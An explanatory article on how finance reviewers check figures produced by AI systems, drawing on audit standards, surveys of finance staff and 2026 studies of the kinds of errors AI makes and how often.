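# Checking AI-generated figures in finance, and what spot-checks miss under deadline pressure

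## What is checked, who checks it and how long it takes

Finance staff turn accounting records into documents that other people act on, such as monthly accounts, board papers, quarterly filings and prospectuses for share sales. They now use AI systems for some of this work, mostly large language models, which generate text, formulas and code from written requests. Goel (2026), in *AI is Co-Writing End-of-Month Financial Reporting. Here's What that Means for Auditors*, lists systems that classify transactions, generate journal entries, reconcile accounts and draft explanations for changes in the figures. Goel heads Maxima, a vendor in this market, so his list is better evidence of what the tools do than of how well they do it.

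Someone has to decide whether the figures are right before the document goes out. Most of the vocabulary for this work comes from review and audit, in the United States largely from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. Its standards bind auditors, not analysts, but the ideas are useful to both. One is that people should describe their checks precisely. The PCAOB's *AS 6101*, on the letters that accountants write for banks selling a company's securities, tells accountants not to use "check", "test" or "reconcile" unless they describe the procedures they mean.

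| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trace to source | Compare a figure with the filing, ledger or contract it came from | The draft gives a loan balance of $8.4m; the reviewer opens the bank's statement and finds $8.4m |
| Recompute | Derive a figure again from source data, independently of the AI's working | The reviewer takes revenue and costs from the ledger and works out the margin without the AI's formula |
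| Spot-check | Trace or recompute some of the figures and accept the rest unchecked | The reviewer traces 40 figures out of 120 and lets the other 80 through |
| Magnitude check | Test whether a figure's size is plausible, without recomputing it | A payroll of $90m for 300 staff means $300,000 each, so the reviewer looks again |
| Materiality | The size or nature of error that could change a reader's decision | On revenue of $50m, a $2,000 slip changes nobody's decision; a $5m slip could |
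| Error rate | The share of AI-produced figures that are wrong before review | 6 wrong figures in a draft of 120: 5% |
| Detection rate | The share of wrong figures that a reviewer recognises as wrong among those examined | The reviewer examines 2 wrong figures and recognises 1: 50% |
| Escaped error | A wrong figure that is still in the document after review | The reviewer corrects 1 of 6 wrong figures; the other 5 have escaped |

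Several errors that are harmless alone can be material together, and the PCAOB's *AU Section 312*, since superseded, considered the effect of misstatements "individually or in the aggregate". Because errors add up, auditors also set a limit for each account, which the PCAOB's *AS 2315* calls tolerable misstatement. This is the most that could be wrong in that account, in combination with errors elsewhere, without making the financial statements as a whole materially wrong. The nature of an error can also matter more than its size. If a loan agreement caps debt at 3.0 times earnings, the difference between 2.98 and 3.02 is tiny but may determine whether the lender can call in the loan.

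### Four kinds of figure

An extracted figure is one that the AI copied out of a document, such as the interest rate in a loan agreement or a competitor's revenue from its annual report. The reviewer checks it by tracing it back to the document and comparing the two numbers. The reviewer also has to check the period, the currency, the subsidiary, whether the figure is in thousands or millions, and whether it is actual or budgeted, because the AI may have copied a number accurately from the wrong column. The figure should be traced to the original document. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* treats originals as more reliable than digitised or otherwise converted copies, because a copy's reliability depends on the controls over its conversion. An AI's own text version of a scanned contract is a converted copy.

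A calculated figure can be wrong in its inputs or its arithmetic. Suppose a draft gives a gross margin of 40%, from revenue of $50m and cost of sales of $30m, but the revenue should have been $48m after customer rebates. Dividing 20 by 50 again still gives 40%. To get the correct 37.5%, the checker has to go back to the ledger and select the inputs again. In the PCAOB's terms, recalculation checks mathematical accuracy, while reperformance is the independent execution of a procedure that company staff originally carried out. Recomputing, as the table defines it, is close to reperformance and takes longer than repeating the arithmetic.

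A figure from a spreadsheet model, say next year's closing cash balance, is harder still. No document contains it, so there is nothing to trace it to, and it sits at the end of a long run of formulas. The reviewer has to examine how the model works. Until recently few people would have received such a model from an AI at all. Ian Schnoor, who directs an accreditation body for financial modellers, dates the first AI tools able to build strong models to February 2026, in ICAEW's *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026), an article from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales. Its checklist for reviewing such models includes:

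- numbers typed into formulas, which stop the model updating when an assumption changes
- formulas that change from one month or year to the next
- a balance sheet that balances only because of a "plug", an amount worked backwards to close the gap
- hidden sheets, rows and columns, and links to other files
- internal checks that work in the first year of the forecast and not in the later ones

Asking the AI about a file is no substitute for checking the file directly. Schnoor describes asking an AI whether a workbook had links to other files. It answered wrongly, then admitted the mistake once he pointed out the links. ICAEW suggests putting the same request to the AI twice in different words and comparing the results. This can expose an unstable answer, but two matching answers may rest on the same wrong input.

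Figures in prose are the easiest to overlook. For "Revenue rose 12% to $50m, driven by new customers," a reviewer needs to trace the $50m to its source and recompute the 12% from this year's and last year's revenue. Both figures should agree with the tables elsewhere in the document. These checks can't verify that new customers drove the increase; for that, the reviewer needs revenue split between new and existing customers. Goel's list of tasks includes drafting explanations of this kind.

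### From preparer to signature

The preparer produces the document with the AI's help, the reviewer checks it before anyone uses it, and a more senior person signs or approves it. In a mid-sized company these might be an analyst, the financial controller and the chief financial officer. AI changes the analyst's position most. An analyst who builds a figure by hand knows where it came from, but one who gets it from an AI knows only if the system kept a usable record of its source or she traces it herself. This makes her the first reviewer of her own document, even if nobody has formally given her that role.

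The controller then often does something closer to a magnitude check than to tracing. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) describes the typical management review as comparing recorded amounts with expected amounts and investigating significant differences. How much this catches depends on its precision. Comparing revenue by product line is normally more precise than comparing total revenue, and a reviewer who investigates only differences close to the materiality threshold is more likely to miss a material error than one who also investigates smaller differences. According to the alert, verifying that someone signed off a review provides little or no evidence, by itself, that the review was effective.

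The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US public company to certify that they have reviewed each quarterly and annual report. They must also certify that, based on their knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and its financial information fairly presents the company's condition in all material respects. They take responsibility for the controls that produced the report, but they do not certify that they have recomputed any figures. The SEC left the procedures to each company and recommended a committee to consider which information is material. The officers therefore rely largely on what their staff tell them, and if staff have accepted a wrong figure, the officers will probably sign it in good faith. A board pack needs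 no such certificate, but the people who approve it rely on staff in the same way.

### Three deadlines

The most frequent deadline is the month-end close, when accountants run a trial balance (a list of every ledger account with its balance), post adjustments, reconcile accounts and combine the subsidiaries into one set of statements. The median company takes 6.0 calendar days from the trial balance to the consolidated monthly statements, according to APQC's *Cycle time in days to complete the monthly consolidated financial statements*, a benchmark covering 10,198 companies. APQC's *Cycle time in days to produce period-end management reports*, which covers 3,287 companies, reports a median of 10.0 days for the management report that goes to senior executives. It is the closest of these benchmarks to one for a board pack. Both benchmarks include weekends and waiting time, so they don't measure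 the hours spent checking.

Some companies are much quicker. *Data bottlenecks stall CFOs' push for faster month-end close*, in CFO Dive, reports a survey by LiveFlow, a software vendor, in which 16% of respondents closed in under three days and 37% in three to five. Review comes near the end of this sequence and the board meeting date rarely changes, so a late subsidiary or a missing reconciliation tends to leave the reviewer less time.

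Investors also read earnings releases. The formal quarterly report, Form 10-Q, is due 40 days after the quarter ends for larger filers and 45 days for the rest. The SEC's May 2026 proposal to let companies report half-yearly would keep the same number of days, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026). Companies often announce results before they file. APQC's *Cycle Time from the Completion of the Quarterly Close to the Release* (2025) reports that many people judge a finance department by how quickly it publishes earnings after closing the books.

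The release is riskier than the filing for two reasons. The year-end audit may still be under way, and the figures may change. *Comfort Letter Procedures* (2005), from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), warns accountants to be cautious when underwriters ask them to work on such figures. The officers' certificate also does not cover Form 8-K, which companies use to furnish their earnings releases, although the SEC still requires controls over what goes into it.

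In a live deal, such as a sale of shares or bonds, the document keeps changing while people check it. The underwriters, the banks that sell the securities, want support for the numbers in the prospectus. Their lawyers often circle the figures they want covered, and the accountants return the pages with "tickmarks". A Practising Law Institute handout, PLI (2023), outlines this routine. Each tickmark can stand for a particular procedure.

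Auditors leave many of the circled figures unchecked. The PCAOB generally limits accountants to figures from records covered by the company's financial reporting controls, which usually excludes headcount and floor space. Mondaq's *Behind the Numbers* describes a Canadian practice that also excludes contracted amounts, average revenue per user and anything introduced by "approximately". An AI can put any of these figures into a draft as easily as revenue, and someone other than the auditor then has to find support for them.

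The accountants' checks also go out of date. Their work stops at a cutoff date, for example five days before the date of their letter, and they must state in the letter that the procedures did not cover the days between the two dates. If the underwriters want another letter when the deal closes, the accountants repeat the procedures as of a new cutoff date, and the new letter relates only to the prospectus as most recently amended.

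### A board pack of 120 figures

This example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. An AI drafts a company's quarterly board pack, the papers that directors read before a meeting. The pack contains 120 figures, some of each kind. The reviewer takes 3 minutes to trace each one, so a full check takes 6 hours. The pack goes out in 2 hours, so the reviewer can trace only 40 figures, and the other 80 will reach the directors untraced.

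Auditors accept this sort of shortfall all the time, but they have to justify it. Under the PCAOB's standard on sampling, they weigh the cost and time of examining all the data against the consequences of a wrong decision. If that does not justify the uncertainty, the only alternative is to examine everything. For the board pack, that would mean sending it four hours late or finding two more reviewers.

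Suppose now that 6 of the 120 figures are wrong and spread evenly through the pack. Four of them lie among the 80 figures that the reviewer never opens, and they escape for that reason alone. The other two lie among the 40 that she does examine. If her detection rate is 50%, she corrects one and accepts the other. Five errors escape, and in general:

escaped errors = wrong figures × (1 − share examined × detection rate)

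A reviewer who has two hours for a six-hour check and recognises half the errors she sees would miss, on average, 6 × (1 − 1/3 × 1/2) = 5 of the 6 errors. If she recognised every error she saw, she would still miss 4 in two hours. With all six hours and the original 50% detection rate, she would miss 3.

The PCAOB divides an auditor's uncertainty in roughly the same way, into sampling and nonsampling risk. Sampling risk is the chance that a sample leads to a different conclusion from a test of every item, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk covers everything else, including failing to recognise a misstatement, which can happen even if the auditor examines every item. It also includes choosing the wrong procedure, such as confirming recorded receivables, the standard's own example, which cannot reveal unrecorded ones. The equivalent in the board pack would be tracing the 40%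 margin to the AI's own worksheet, which shows the same figure.

Adding time or reviewers reduces the number of wrong figures that go unexamined. It does much less to prevent a reviewer from accepting a wrong figure because she chose a poor procedure or grew complacent about a system that is usually right. The tick beside an accepted error also gives the chief financial officer a reason not to look at it again.

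## What finance professionals report about checking AI output

The 2026 surveys of finance staff record people's own accounts of how long they spend checking AI output, how often they check it, and whether they think they have missed errors. None of the surveys measures what share of the figures reviewers check or what share of the errors in those figures they catch, though the number of errors left in a board pack depends on both.

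Software vendors paid for most of these surveys. The Daily Upside's *CFOs Add AI Fact-Checking to Duty List* and ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop* both report a Datarails poll of finance leaders. Hebbia's *7 in 10 Finance Teams Say AI Is Faster* covers people who work on deals and investments. Macabacus (2026) surveyed users of its own software, and Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026) has the largest sample. The exception is ACCA's *AI driving increased use of real-time data by accountants* (2026), which reports a survey by two professional bodies, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants and Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand (CA ANZ).

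| Survey | Who answered, and when | What it asked about | Sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datarails | 270 CFOs and other finance leaders, at companies with at least 1,000 staff and $100m in revenue; July 2026 | Share of working time spent verifying or correcting AI output | Sells financial planning software |
| Hebbia | 510 US professionals in investment banking, asset management and financial advice; 28 April to 9 May 2026 | How often they manually verify or re-create AI output; how far their firm trusts AI with complex tasks | Sells AI research tools that cite their sources |
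| Macabacus | Its own users; the release gives no number of respondents and no dates | Whether an AI error reached a client or internal decision-maker in the past 12 months | Sells tools for building and checking models and presentations |
| Workiva | 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, 847 of them C-level, plus 367 institutional investors; May 2026 | Confidence in AI output without human review; whether internal audits found AI errors that got out | Sells a reporting platform with traceable data |
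| ACCA and CA ANZ | 1,600 finance professionals worldwide; published July 2026 | Concern about the integrity and verifiability of AI-generated insights | ACCA is launching a certificate in AI for finance staff |

The releases and articles paraphrase the survey questions instead of quoting them, so it's hard to know what respondents thought they were agreeing to. "Verify" could mean tracing every figure to a filing, or reading the page and noticing no obvious errors.

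### Time spent checking

In the Datarails survey, 96% of finance leaders said they spend at least 10% of their working time verifying or correcting AI output. The Daily Upside reports that for roughly a third, this can take up to half the day. ITPro reports that 8% spend more than half their time on it, and that finance teams spend an average of 26% of the week, or a little over ten hours out of 40. The team average is presumably the leaders' estimate, since they answered the survey.

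Ten per cent of a 40-hour week is four hours, which at the board pack's three minutes a figure would be enough to trace 80 figures, or two-thirds of one pack. But the question combines verifying with correcting, and a team with a bad system may spend most of its hours correcting errors it has already found. More reported hours could therefore mean more careful checking, worse output or slower access to the sources. Among leaders whose data sat in disconnected systems, 76% spent more than a quarter of their time on AI verification. Worse output or slower access could explain that at least as well as more careful checking.

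The leaders have reason to check, since 56% said in the same survey that team members had received materially different outputs from the same prompt and data. Asking twice, as ICAEW advises, should expose this inconsistency, although the survey doesn't show how often it happens.

Hebbia's main result is that 59% of respondents manually verify or re-create AI output all or most of the time. This comes closest to measuring the share of figures examined, but it counts people, not figures. It is also unclear what counts as verifying, so a reviewer who traces 40 of the 120 figures in every board pack could truthfully answer that she checks AI output all of the time. A much smaller problem is that Hebbia's margin of error of about 3 percentage points looks too small, since a simple random sample of 510 people would have a margin of about 4.3 points.

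Some leaders require a further audit done only by humans. In Hebbia's survey, 62% of respondents said this audit adds four or more days to a typical live deal, and 8% said it adds more than 14. Hebbia presents this time as a delay that its product can reduce, but it doesn't report how many errors the audits caught, so it is unclear whether the time was wasted.

### Errors that got through

Macabacus reports that 62% of respondents believe an AI-generated error reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past 12 months. According to its release, 46% said an error had "probably" landed in a finished document without anyone catching it. If the 46% are part of the 62%, as the wording suggests, then most of the 62% only suspected an error, perhaps with good reason, and just 16% of all respondents were surer than "probably".

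Of the executives Workiva surveyed, 26% said that internal audits had detected AI errors that reached external audiences or board members. This is firmer evidence than a guess about unseen errors, because someone had found these. But a company that never audits its AI output can't report such a finding, and the figure doesn't distinguish one wrong footnote from fifty wrong revenue figures.

Neither percentage measures how often errors occur or how often checks catch them. Respondents are least able to report the errors that matter most here, which are those that got past the checks and that nobody has noticed. People outside the company may find some of these. FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*, which also covers the Workiva survey, reports that 47% of the investors say they actively look for AI errors in company disclosures.

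### Why people who trust the AI still check it

Hebbia found that about 62% of respondents say their firm fully or mostly trusts AI with complex tasks, with only minimal or targeted manual checks. Since 59% of respondents say they verify or re-create the output all or most of the time, at least 21% must have given both answers. Among respondents at firms with full trust, 84% check that often. Hebbia's heading describes these firms as ones that "verify every output", which overstates "all or most of the time", and its write-up doesn't give the number of respondents in the full-trust group.

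Part of the gap may arise because one question is about the firm's attitude and the other is about the respondent's own habits. An analyst at a bank whose management is enthusiastic about AI may still check figures against the source filing, because her name is on the financial model. Respondents may also overstate how much they check, because professionals are expected to do it.

The two answers can also be consistent. Suppose the AI gets 99% of figures right, so any one figure deserves a good deal of trust. If errors occur independently, a pack of 120 figures still has about a 70% chance (1 − 0.99^120) of containing at least one wrong figure, so a reviewer responsible for the whole pack has good reason to check it. This probably explains why only 5% of the leaders in the Datarails survey would give an AI-produced financial report to the board without human review, according to ITPro.

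Finance professionals' confidence in AI output may have little to do with a considered estimate of its error rate. Workiva found that 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in AI output without human review, yet only 11% thought their data was good enough for AI use. FM magazine puts the confidence figure for practitioners at 76%, so the people further from the work were slightly more confident. Macabacus found the reverse, with 43% of analysts and associates saying AI had made them more confident in their work, against 29% of vice-presidents, directors and managing directors. These results don't support a general rule about seniority, because the Macabacus question was about respondents' own work and the other was about the AI's accuracy.

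Distrust can also be only loosely related to accuracy. Gies College of Business (2026) describes two experiments on auditors who receive AI-supported advice from specialists. According to the researchers, auditors who feel their AI skills are inadequate defensively discount the advice even when it is good. Such auditors might recheck sound figures for reasons unrelated to the AI's error rate.

The ACCA and CA ANZ survey found that 93% of finance professionals were concerned about the integrity and verifiability of AI-generated insights, but it did not measure what they do about it. It also found that 72% had basic or no skills in generative AI. This lack of skill matters less for checking extracted figures, because tracing a loan balance to a bank statement, for example, requires no knowledge of AI.

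### When accountants overrule the software

Records from accounting software come closer to showing what people do. For *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) worked with a company that makes AI-based accounting software, combining a survey of 277 accountants with data on hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and mid-sized firms. The software proposes a category for a transaction, such as travel or rent, and attaches a numerical confidence score.

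More experienced accountants stepped in more often when the AI's confidence score was low. Junior staff were more likely to accept the output even when the software had marked it as uncertain, according to *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025), an article from Stanford's business school. The researchers are more careful in a passage that CFO Dive quotes. They write that less experienced accountants "may rely on the AI even when its confidence is low", or may make too little use of its suggestions.

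MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* adds that accountants in general tended to follow the AI on uncertain transactions. It says only that experienced staff may be better at interpreting the scores. Experienced staff also used the AI for different tasks. A one-standard-deviation increase in experience went with 6% more use of AI for categorising transactions and 3% less for accruals, which are costs or income that belong to a period before the cash moves. These estimates come from the paper, as quoted in *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) on the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics. Experienced accountants therefore seem to have kept more of the judgment-heavy work away from the software and watched its uncertain answers more closely.

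This is better evidence on how people choose than any of the surveys, but intervening doesn't always mean catching an error, because an accountant can overrule a correct suggestion. A suggestion with a high score can also be wrong.

Confidence scores can understate accuracy. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) tested software that extracted balances, minimum payments and dates from statements. It reports an average confidence of 0.781 but nearly perfect accuracy on the three fields. Anyone who read 0.781 as a 22% error rate would have expected about 26 wrong figures in a pack of 120, although the software made only isolated errors in the test.

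Some invoice software already sends items to human reviewers when its confidence score for the vendor, property or ledger account is low, according to Northeastern University's *Learning from Accountants* (2026). For this to work well, the scores should be calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten items scored 0.9 are right. Even then, according to the article, calibration describes the scores as a group and doesn't guarantee any single one. Important figures therefore still need to be traced, even when their scores are high.

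### Comparing AI users with non-users

Choi and Xie also found that accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who didn't and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner, roughly 14 days after month-end instead of nearly 22. Extensive users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, about 3.5 hours a week, and more on client communication and quality assurance. CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025) notes that the number of unique clients overall did not differ significantly, which makes the 55% less striking.

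The study's evidence on quality is a 12% increase in ledger granularity, the number of different accounts a firm uses to categorise transactions. Murray gives the example of splitting payroll into bonuses, benefits and meals. More detailed categories make a report more informative if the entries are right, but the increase doesn't show that they are. Having more accounts also gives a bookkeeper more ways to miscategorise a transaction.

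The firms in the comparison chose to use AI, a selection problem the researchers acknowledge in their trial registration. A well-run firm may adopt new software early, but it would have closed its books quickly without it. The survey sample is selective too, since almost all of the 277 accountants used the partner company's product. The first registration, *Generative AI in Financial Reporting* (Choi and Xie, 2024), described a randomised controlled trial. The 2025 version relies on the partner's field data and adds a separate experiment to address part of the selection problem.

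In that experiment, accountants do set tasks such as categorising transactions, and a coin flip decides who gets AI help. The plan was for about 300 accountants, with 50 using AI, 50 working without it and 200 answering a survey. Sex, Drugs and Economics reports that in the pilot, the group with AI finished faster and categorised more accurately. Random assignment makes this a fairer comparison than the one between firms, though a pilot is only a first indication. The result also doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes the accountants caught, because if the AI was usually right, accuracy would rise even among accountants who accepted everything it proposed.

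### Observing accountants at one firm

In a year-long study for the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland (ICAS), researchers from Manchester and Aston universities studied Beever and Struthers, a mid-tier UK accounting firm. They used surveys of more than 200 staff, 50 interviews and four case studies (ICAS, 2026). They also used chat logs and in-person observation, according to the University of Manchester's *Helping accountants use generative AI responsibly and effectively*.

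In the firm's surveys, 72% worried that generative AI could produce errors or wrong decisions. While 74% said it made their tasks faster, only 22% reported a substantial increase in their overall rate of work. Review could explain some of that gap, but so could the kind of work involved. Much of what these accountants had to check was prose, since the most common uses were writing emails and editing text (53%) and summarising meetings or documents (46%). Only about a third of staff used AI for spreadsheets or other software-based tasks.

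In its early findings, the Manchester team reported that AI summaries saved time but risked dropping crucial context, and that the AI's assumptions could blur who was responsible for a judgment. A summary can therefore mislead even when every number in it matches its source, for example by leaving out the one-off sale that produced the profit.

ICAS's *Generative AI and Professional Judgement in Accounting* (2026) collects the four case studies. They all come from one firm, so they are more useful for understanding how checking fits into a working day than for estimating how common any habit is. Chat logs record what an accountant asked the AI but not whether she then opened the ledger, which an observer at the next desk can see. However, ICAS's announcement of the findings gives no count of figures traced or errors caught.

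## How AI-generated figures go wrong

Most of the wrong figures that researchers find in recent AI output are real numbers used in the wrong place. For example, the AI copies last year's revenue or a subsidiary's headcount with every digit correct. The table shows the common errors, using invented figures for the company with the 120-figure board pack. The company is reporting on its second quarter.

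| Error | Correct figure | Figure in the draft | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong period | Revenue of $50.0m | $44.6m | The AI copied the same quarter of last year from the next column |
| Year-to-date figure | Revenue of $50.0m | $96.0m | The AI copied the total for the six months |
| Another company's figure | A competitor's revenue of $310m | $31m | The AI opened the accounts of a company with a similar name |
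| Wrong unit | Interest cost of $850,000 | $850 | The AI missed a note saying "in thousands" |
| Wrong sign | Cash outflow of $3.0m | Cash inflow of $3.0m | The AI dropped the brackets that marked an outflow |
| Wrong definition | Free cash flow of $5m | $9m | The AI gave operating cash flow, before $4m of capital spending |
| Wrong numerator | Gross margin of 40% | 12% | The AI divided operating profit of $6m by revenue, instead of gross profit of $20m |
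| Transposed digits | Receivables of $38.6m | $36.8m | The AI swapped two digits |
| Invented value | No source gives an order backlog | $14.2m | The AI supplied a plausible number |

### Wrong period, company or definition

Filings often print the latest quarter, the year to date and last year's figures side by side, so an AI can pick the wrong column. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 540 questions about SEC filings. One model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reported 7,832 as the current portion of Microsoft's long-term debt at the end of fiscal 2026. That number came from a first-quarter report, and the year-end figure was 9,227.

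Full-year figures can slip into a quarterly report in the same way. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 memos on 30 large companies from official filings. One memo on Home Depot's fourth quarter gives net sales of $39.7 billion, then lists sales of building materials, decor and hardlines at $52.8 billion, $51.8 billion and $48.6 billion. The last three figures add up to $153.2 billion, nearly four times the quarter's net sales, so they are presumably for the full year.

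Comparisons between companies can also mix periods. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to determine whether Walmart or Tesla had the lower concentration ratio, and compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024.

AI can also confuse companies with similar names. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper for Spain's securities regulator, reports that a chatbot assessing the Spanish travel-technology company Amadeus IT Group used the financial statements of Amadeus Fire AG. The AI may also give one firm's figure as the total for its corporate group. Zhu and colleagues asked how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, answered 256, the holding of one firm in the group, when the whole group held 2,854,645.

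A wrong definition can produce a figure very close to the right one. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, gave ExxonMobil's current debt as 4,892, which was only the long-term debt due within a year. The correct total was 4,955. The 1.3% difference is too small for anyone to notice from the size of the number. In a calculated figure, the wrong choice may be in the numerator or the denominator. One of the agents in Guan and colleagues' paper divided by total company revenue and put Caterpillar's Resource Industries segment at 19.1% of revenue. Dividing by the revenue of the reportable segments, which the agent had also retrieved, would have given 17.5%.

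Sometimes the person asking doesn't specify which definition of a financial measure to use. An article from XBRL International, the body behind the tagging format for company filings, describes a question about companies whose revenue had increased. The filing data contained several revenue concepts, so the AI had to guess which one to use, and the same question produced five different results.

### Wrong units, signs and digits

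A unit error usually changes a figure by a factor of a thousand or a million. In a table of deferred pay at JPMorgan, Claude Opus 5.5 read a column in dollars as thousands of dollars and turned $542 into $0.54 million. Currency errors can be harder to see. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found a calculation that combined debt in dollars with a market value in euros.

An AI can get the arithmetic right and still report the wrong direction of change. An agent working on Citibank's pension expense correctly calculated −27 + 21 = −6, then reported a $6 million increase. Zhu and colleagues looked at 350 statements where the AI gave a direction of change and had the digits right, whether copied or calculated. The direction was wrong in 20 of them.

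Simple copying errors seem to be less common now. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the digits and arithmetic matched the source in 95% to 99% of the claims they could score, depending on the model. That test used text filings, though, and a poor scan of a bank statement may well be harder to read. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) lists dropped rows, transposed digits and missing minus signs among the faults in AI conversions of bank statements. A dropped row is hard for a reviewer to spot because every remaining row agrees with the statement and only the total is wrong.

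### Invented and missing values

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk give the example of an invented closing share price of 18.40, which appeared nowhere in the available data. Other invented figures start from something real. One chatbot turned a description of a company as "overvalued" into a price-to-earnings ratio of 22. Another replaced missing earnings with zero and used the zero in further calculations.

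The opposite error is to say that a figure doesn't exist. The Home Depot memo states that comparable sales growth was "not disclosed", although the company's earnings release reports a 0.8% increase. A reviewer who traces only the numbers in a draft would miss this error.

### Errors in spreadsheet models

A spreadsheet model can contain any of these errors in its inputs, and its formulas can add more. Three faults on ICAEW's checklist are easier to recognise in numerical examples.

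- **A typed-in number.** Revenue is $100m this year, and the formula for next year multiplies it by 1.05. When the finance team lowers the growth assumption from 5% to 3%, the forecast stays at $105m instead of falling to $103m.
- **A formula that changes across periods.** From January to June, total costs include insurance of $0.3m a month. From July the formula stops one row short and leaves the insurance out, which understates costs for the second half by $1.8m. ICAEW calls AI "notorious" for changing formulas along a forecast.
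- **A balancing entry.** The model adds a new $2m loan to cash but not to debt. Assets come to $82m, liabilities and equity to $80m, and the AI closes the gap with $2m of "other liabilities". The balance sheet now balances, but reported debt is $2m too low.

The balancing entry does more damage than an open gap. A reviewer who sees a balance sheet out by $2m knows that something is wrong, and the balancing entry removes that warning without correcting the debt. A typed-in number can be harmless for months, until somebody changes the assumption and relies on the result.

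### Why a real number is harder to notice than an invented one

Suppose the reviewer searches the source documents for each figure in the draft. She won't find the invented backlog of $14.2m, but she will find revenue of $96.0m in the company's own accounts, in a row labelled "revenue". She has to read the column heading to see that it covers six months. Point72's 256 shares would pass a simple search for the same reason. A citation to the page where the wrong number appears doesn't help much. An invented figure is easier to catch only if somebody searches for it, because one of a sensible size is no easier to spot on the page.

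The best evidence on how often each happens comes from a study of 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023. The researchers asked an AI for 26 accounting measures and gave it each report as plain text, as HTML (the format of a web page) or in XBRL, which uses machine-readable tags to identify each reported figure. In *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*, Lugo reports error rates of 18.24% for text, 15.75% for HTML and 9.19% for XBRL. When the AI was given the filing, invented values stayed below 2%. Most of the errors were real figures that it had misread or taken from the wrong line.

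Markelevich (2025), one of the researchers, reports scale error rates (such as reading thousands as millions) of 8.16% for text, 5.81% for HTML and 0.11% for XBRL, which records amounts in single dollars. Subtracting these from the overall error rates leaves 10.1% for text, 9.9% for HTML and 9.1% for XBRL. Nearly all of the overall improvement therefore came from getting the units right, and XBRL's tags did little to stop the AI from choosing the wrong item.

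XBRL reduced errors more for figures in the notes to the accounts, where the error rate fell from 29.19% with text to 7.37% with XBRL, than for the main statements, where it fell from 16.99% to 9.46%. The study predates the current models, so its percentages are probably too high for a current system, though Markelevich told Lugo that a rerun with a newer version of Google's Gemini produced more mistakes in some areas.

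Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern with 2026 models. They call a figure "right number, wrong account" when its digits match the source but it belongs to another company, item, period or unit. Such errors made up 68% to 82% of the claims that failed at least one of their checks. This includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, and without those cases the share falls to between 54% and 72%.

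### FinVerify's classification of agent failures

Guan and colleagues built FinVerify, a system for checking financial claims, after sorting 190 wrong answers by AI agents. The answers came from a public dataset of 357 multi-step financial analyses. Each wrong answer went into one category, according to the earliest cause of the error:

- missing, wrong or unsupported evidence: 145 (76.3%)
- wrong definition, method, formula or interpretation: 32 (16.8%)
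- figures that are not comparable, for example in entity, unit or basis: 8 (4.2%)
- wrong, stale or unavailable period: 3 (1.6%)
- arithmetic, sign or accounting-identity error: 2 (1.1%)

If this is roughly right, a reviewer who only repeats the AI's arithmetic would catch about one failure in a hundred. The exact shares are less reliable, because a single call to a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned each label and nobody checked the labels by hand. The first category is also very broad. For example, one agent used the wrong table and reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen 8.9%, when it had risen 65.6%. That error could reasonably be classed as either evidence or definition. The low count for periods may also partly reflect how the model interpreted the categories.

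Xiao-Yang Liu of Columbia University co-authored *FinVerify*, *NumTrace* and the memo study, so the three papers are not fully independent. The study of annual reports, by a separate group, also found that misread figures outnumber invented ones.

### Error rates in 2026 tests

The same AI model's error rate can vary more than tenfold from one finance task to another. The bookkeeping rows in this table come from *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark*, a test by DualEntry, which sells AI accounting software.

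| Task | Model and date | Share wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing investment memos from filings | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and qwen3.8-flash; June and August 2026 | 1.2% to 1.8% of claims contradicted by the filings | Luo and colleagues |
| Reporting figures from financial statements | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash; October 2026 | 1.8%, 0.7% and 7.5% of claims attached to the wrong company, item, period or unit | Zhu and colleagues |
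| Reporting fund managers' shareholdings | The same three models; October 2026 | 18.2%, 17.3% and 34.6%, counted in the same way | Zhu and colleagues |
| Calculating from a passage and a table (two test sets) | Claude Haiku 4.5; 2026 | 9.1% and 16.1% of answers | Guan and colleagues |
| Calculating subtotals in financial statements | Claude Haiku 4.5; 2026 | 16% of answers | Guan and colleagues |
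| Classifying transactions and writing journal entries | Claude Opus 4.7; April 2026 | About 8% of tasks | DualEntry |
| Month-end close | Claude Opus 4.7; April 2026 | 50% of tasks | DualEntry |

The rows measure different things, so their order is only a rough guide to difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, well behind the strongest ones, so its results are weak evidence of how Claude Opus 5.5 would score on the same calculations.

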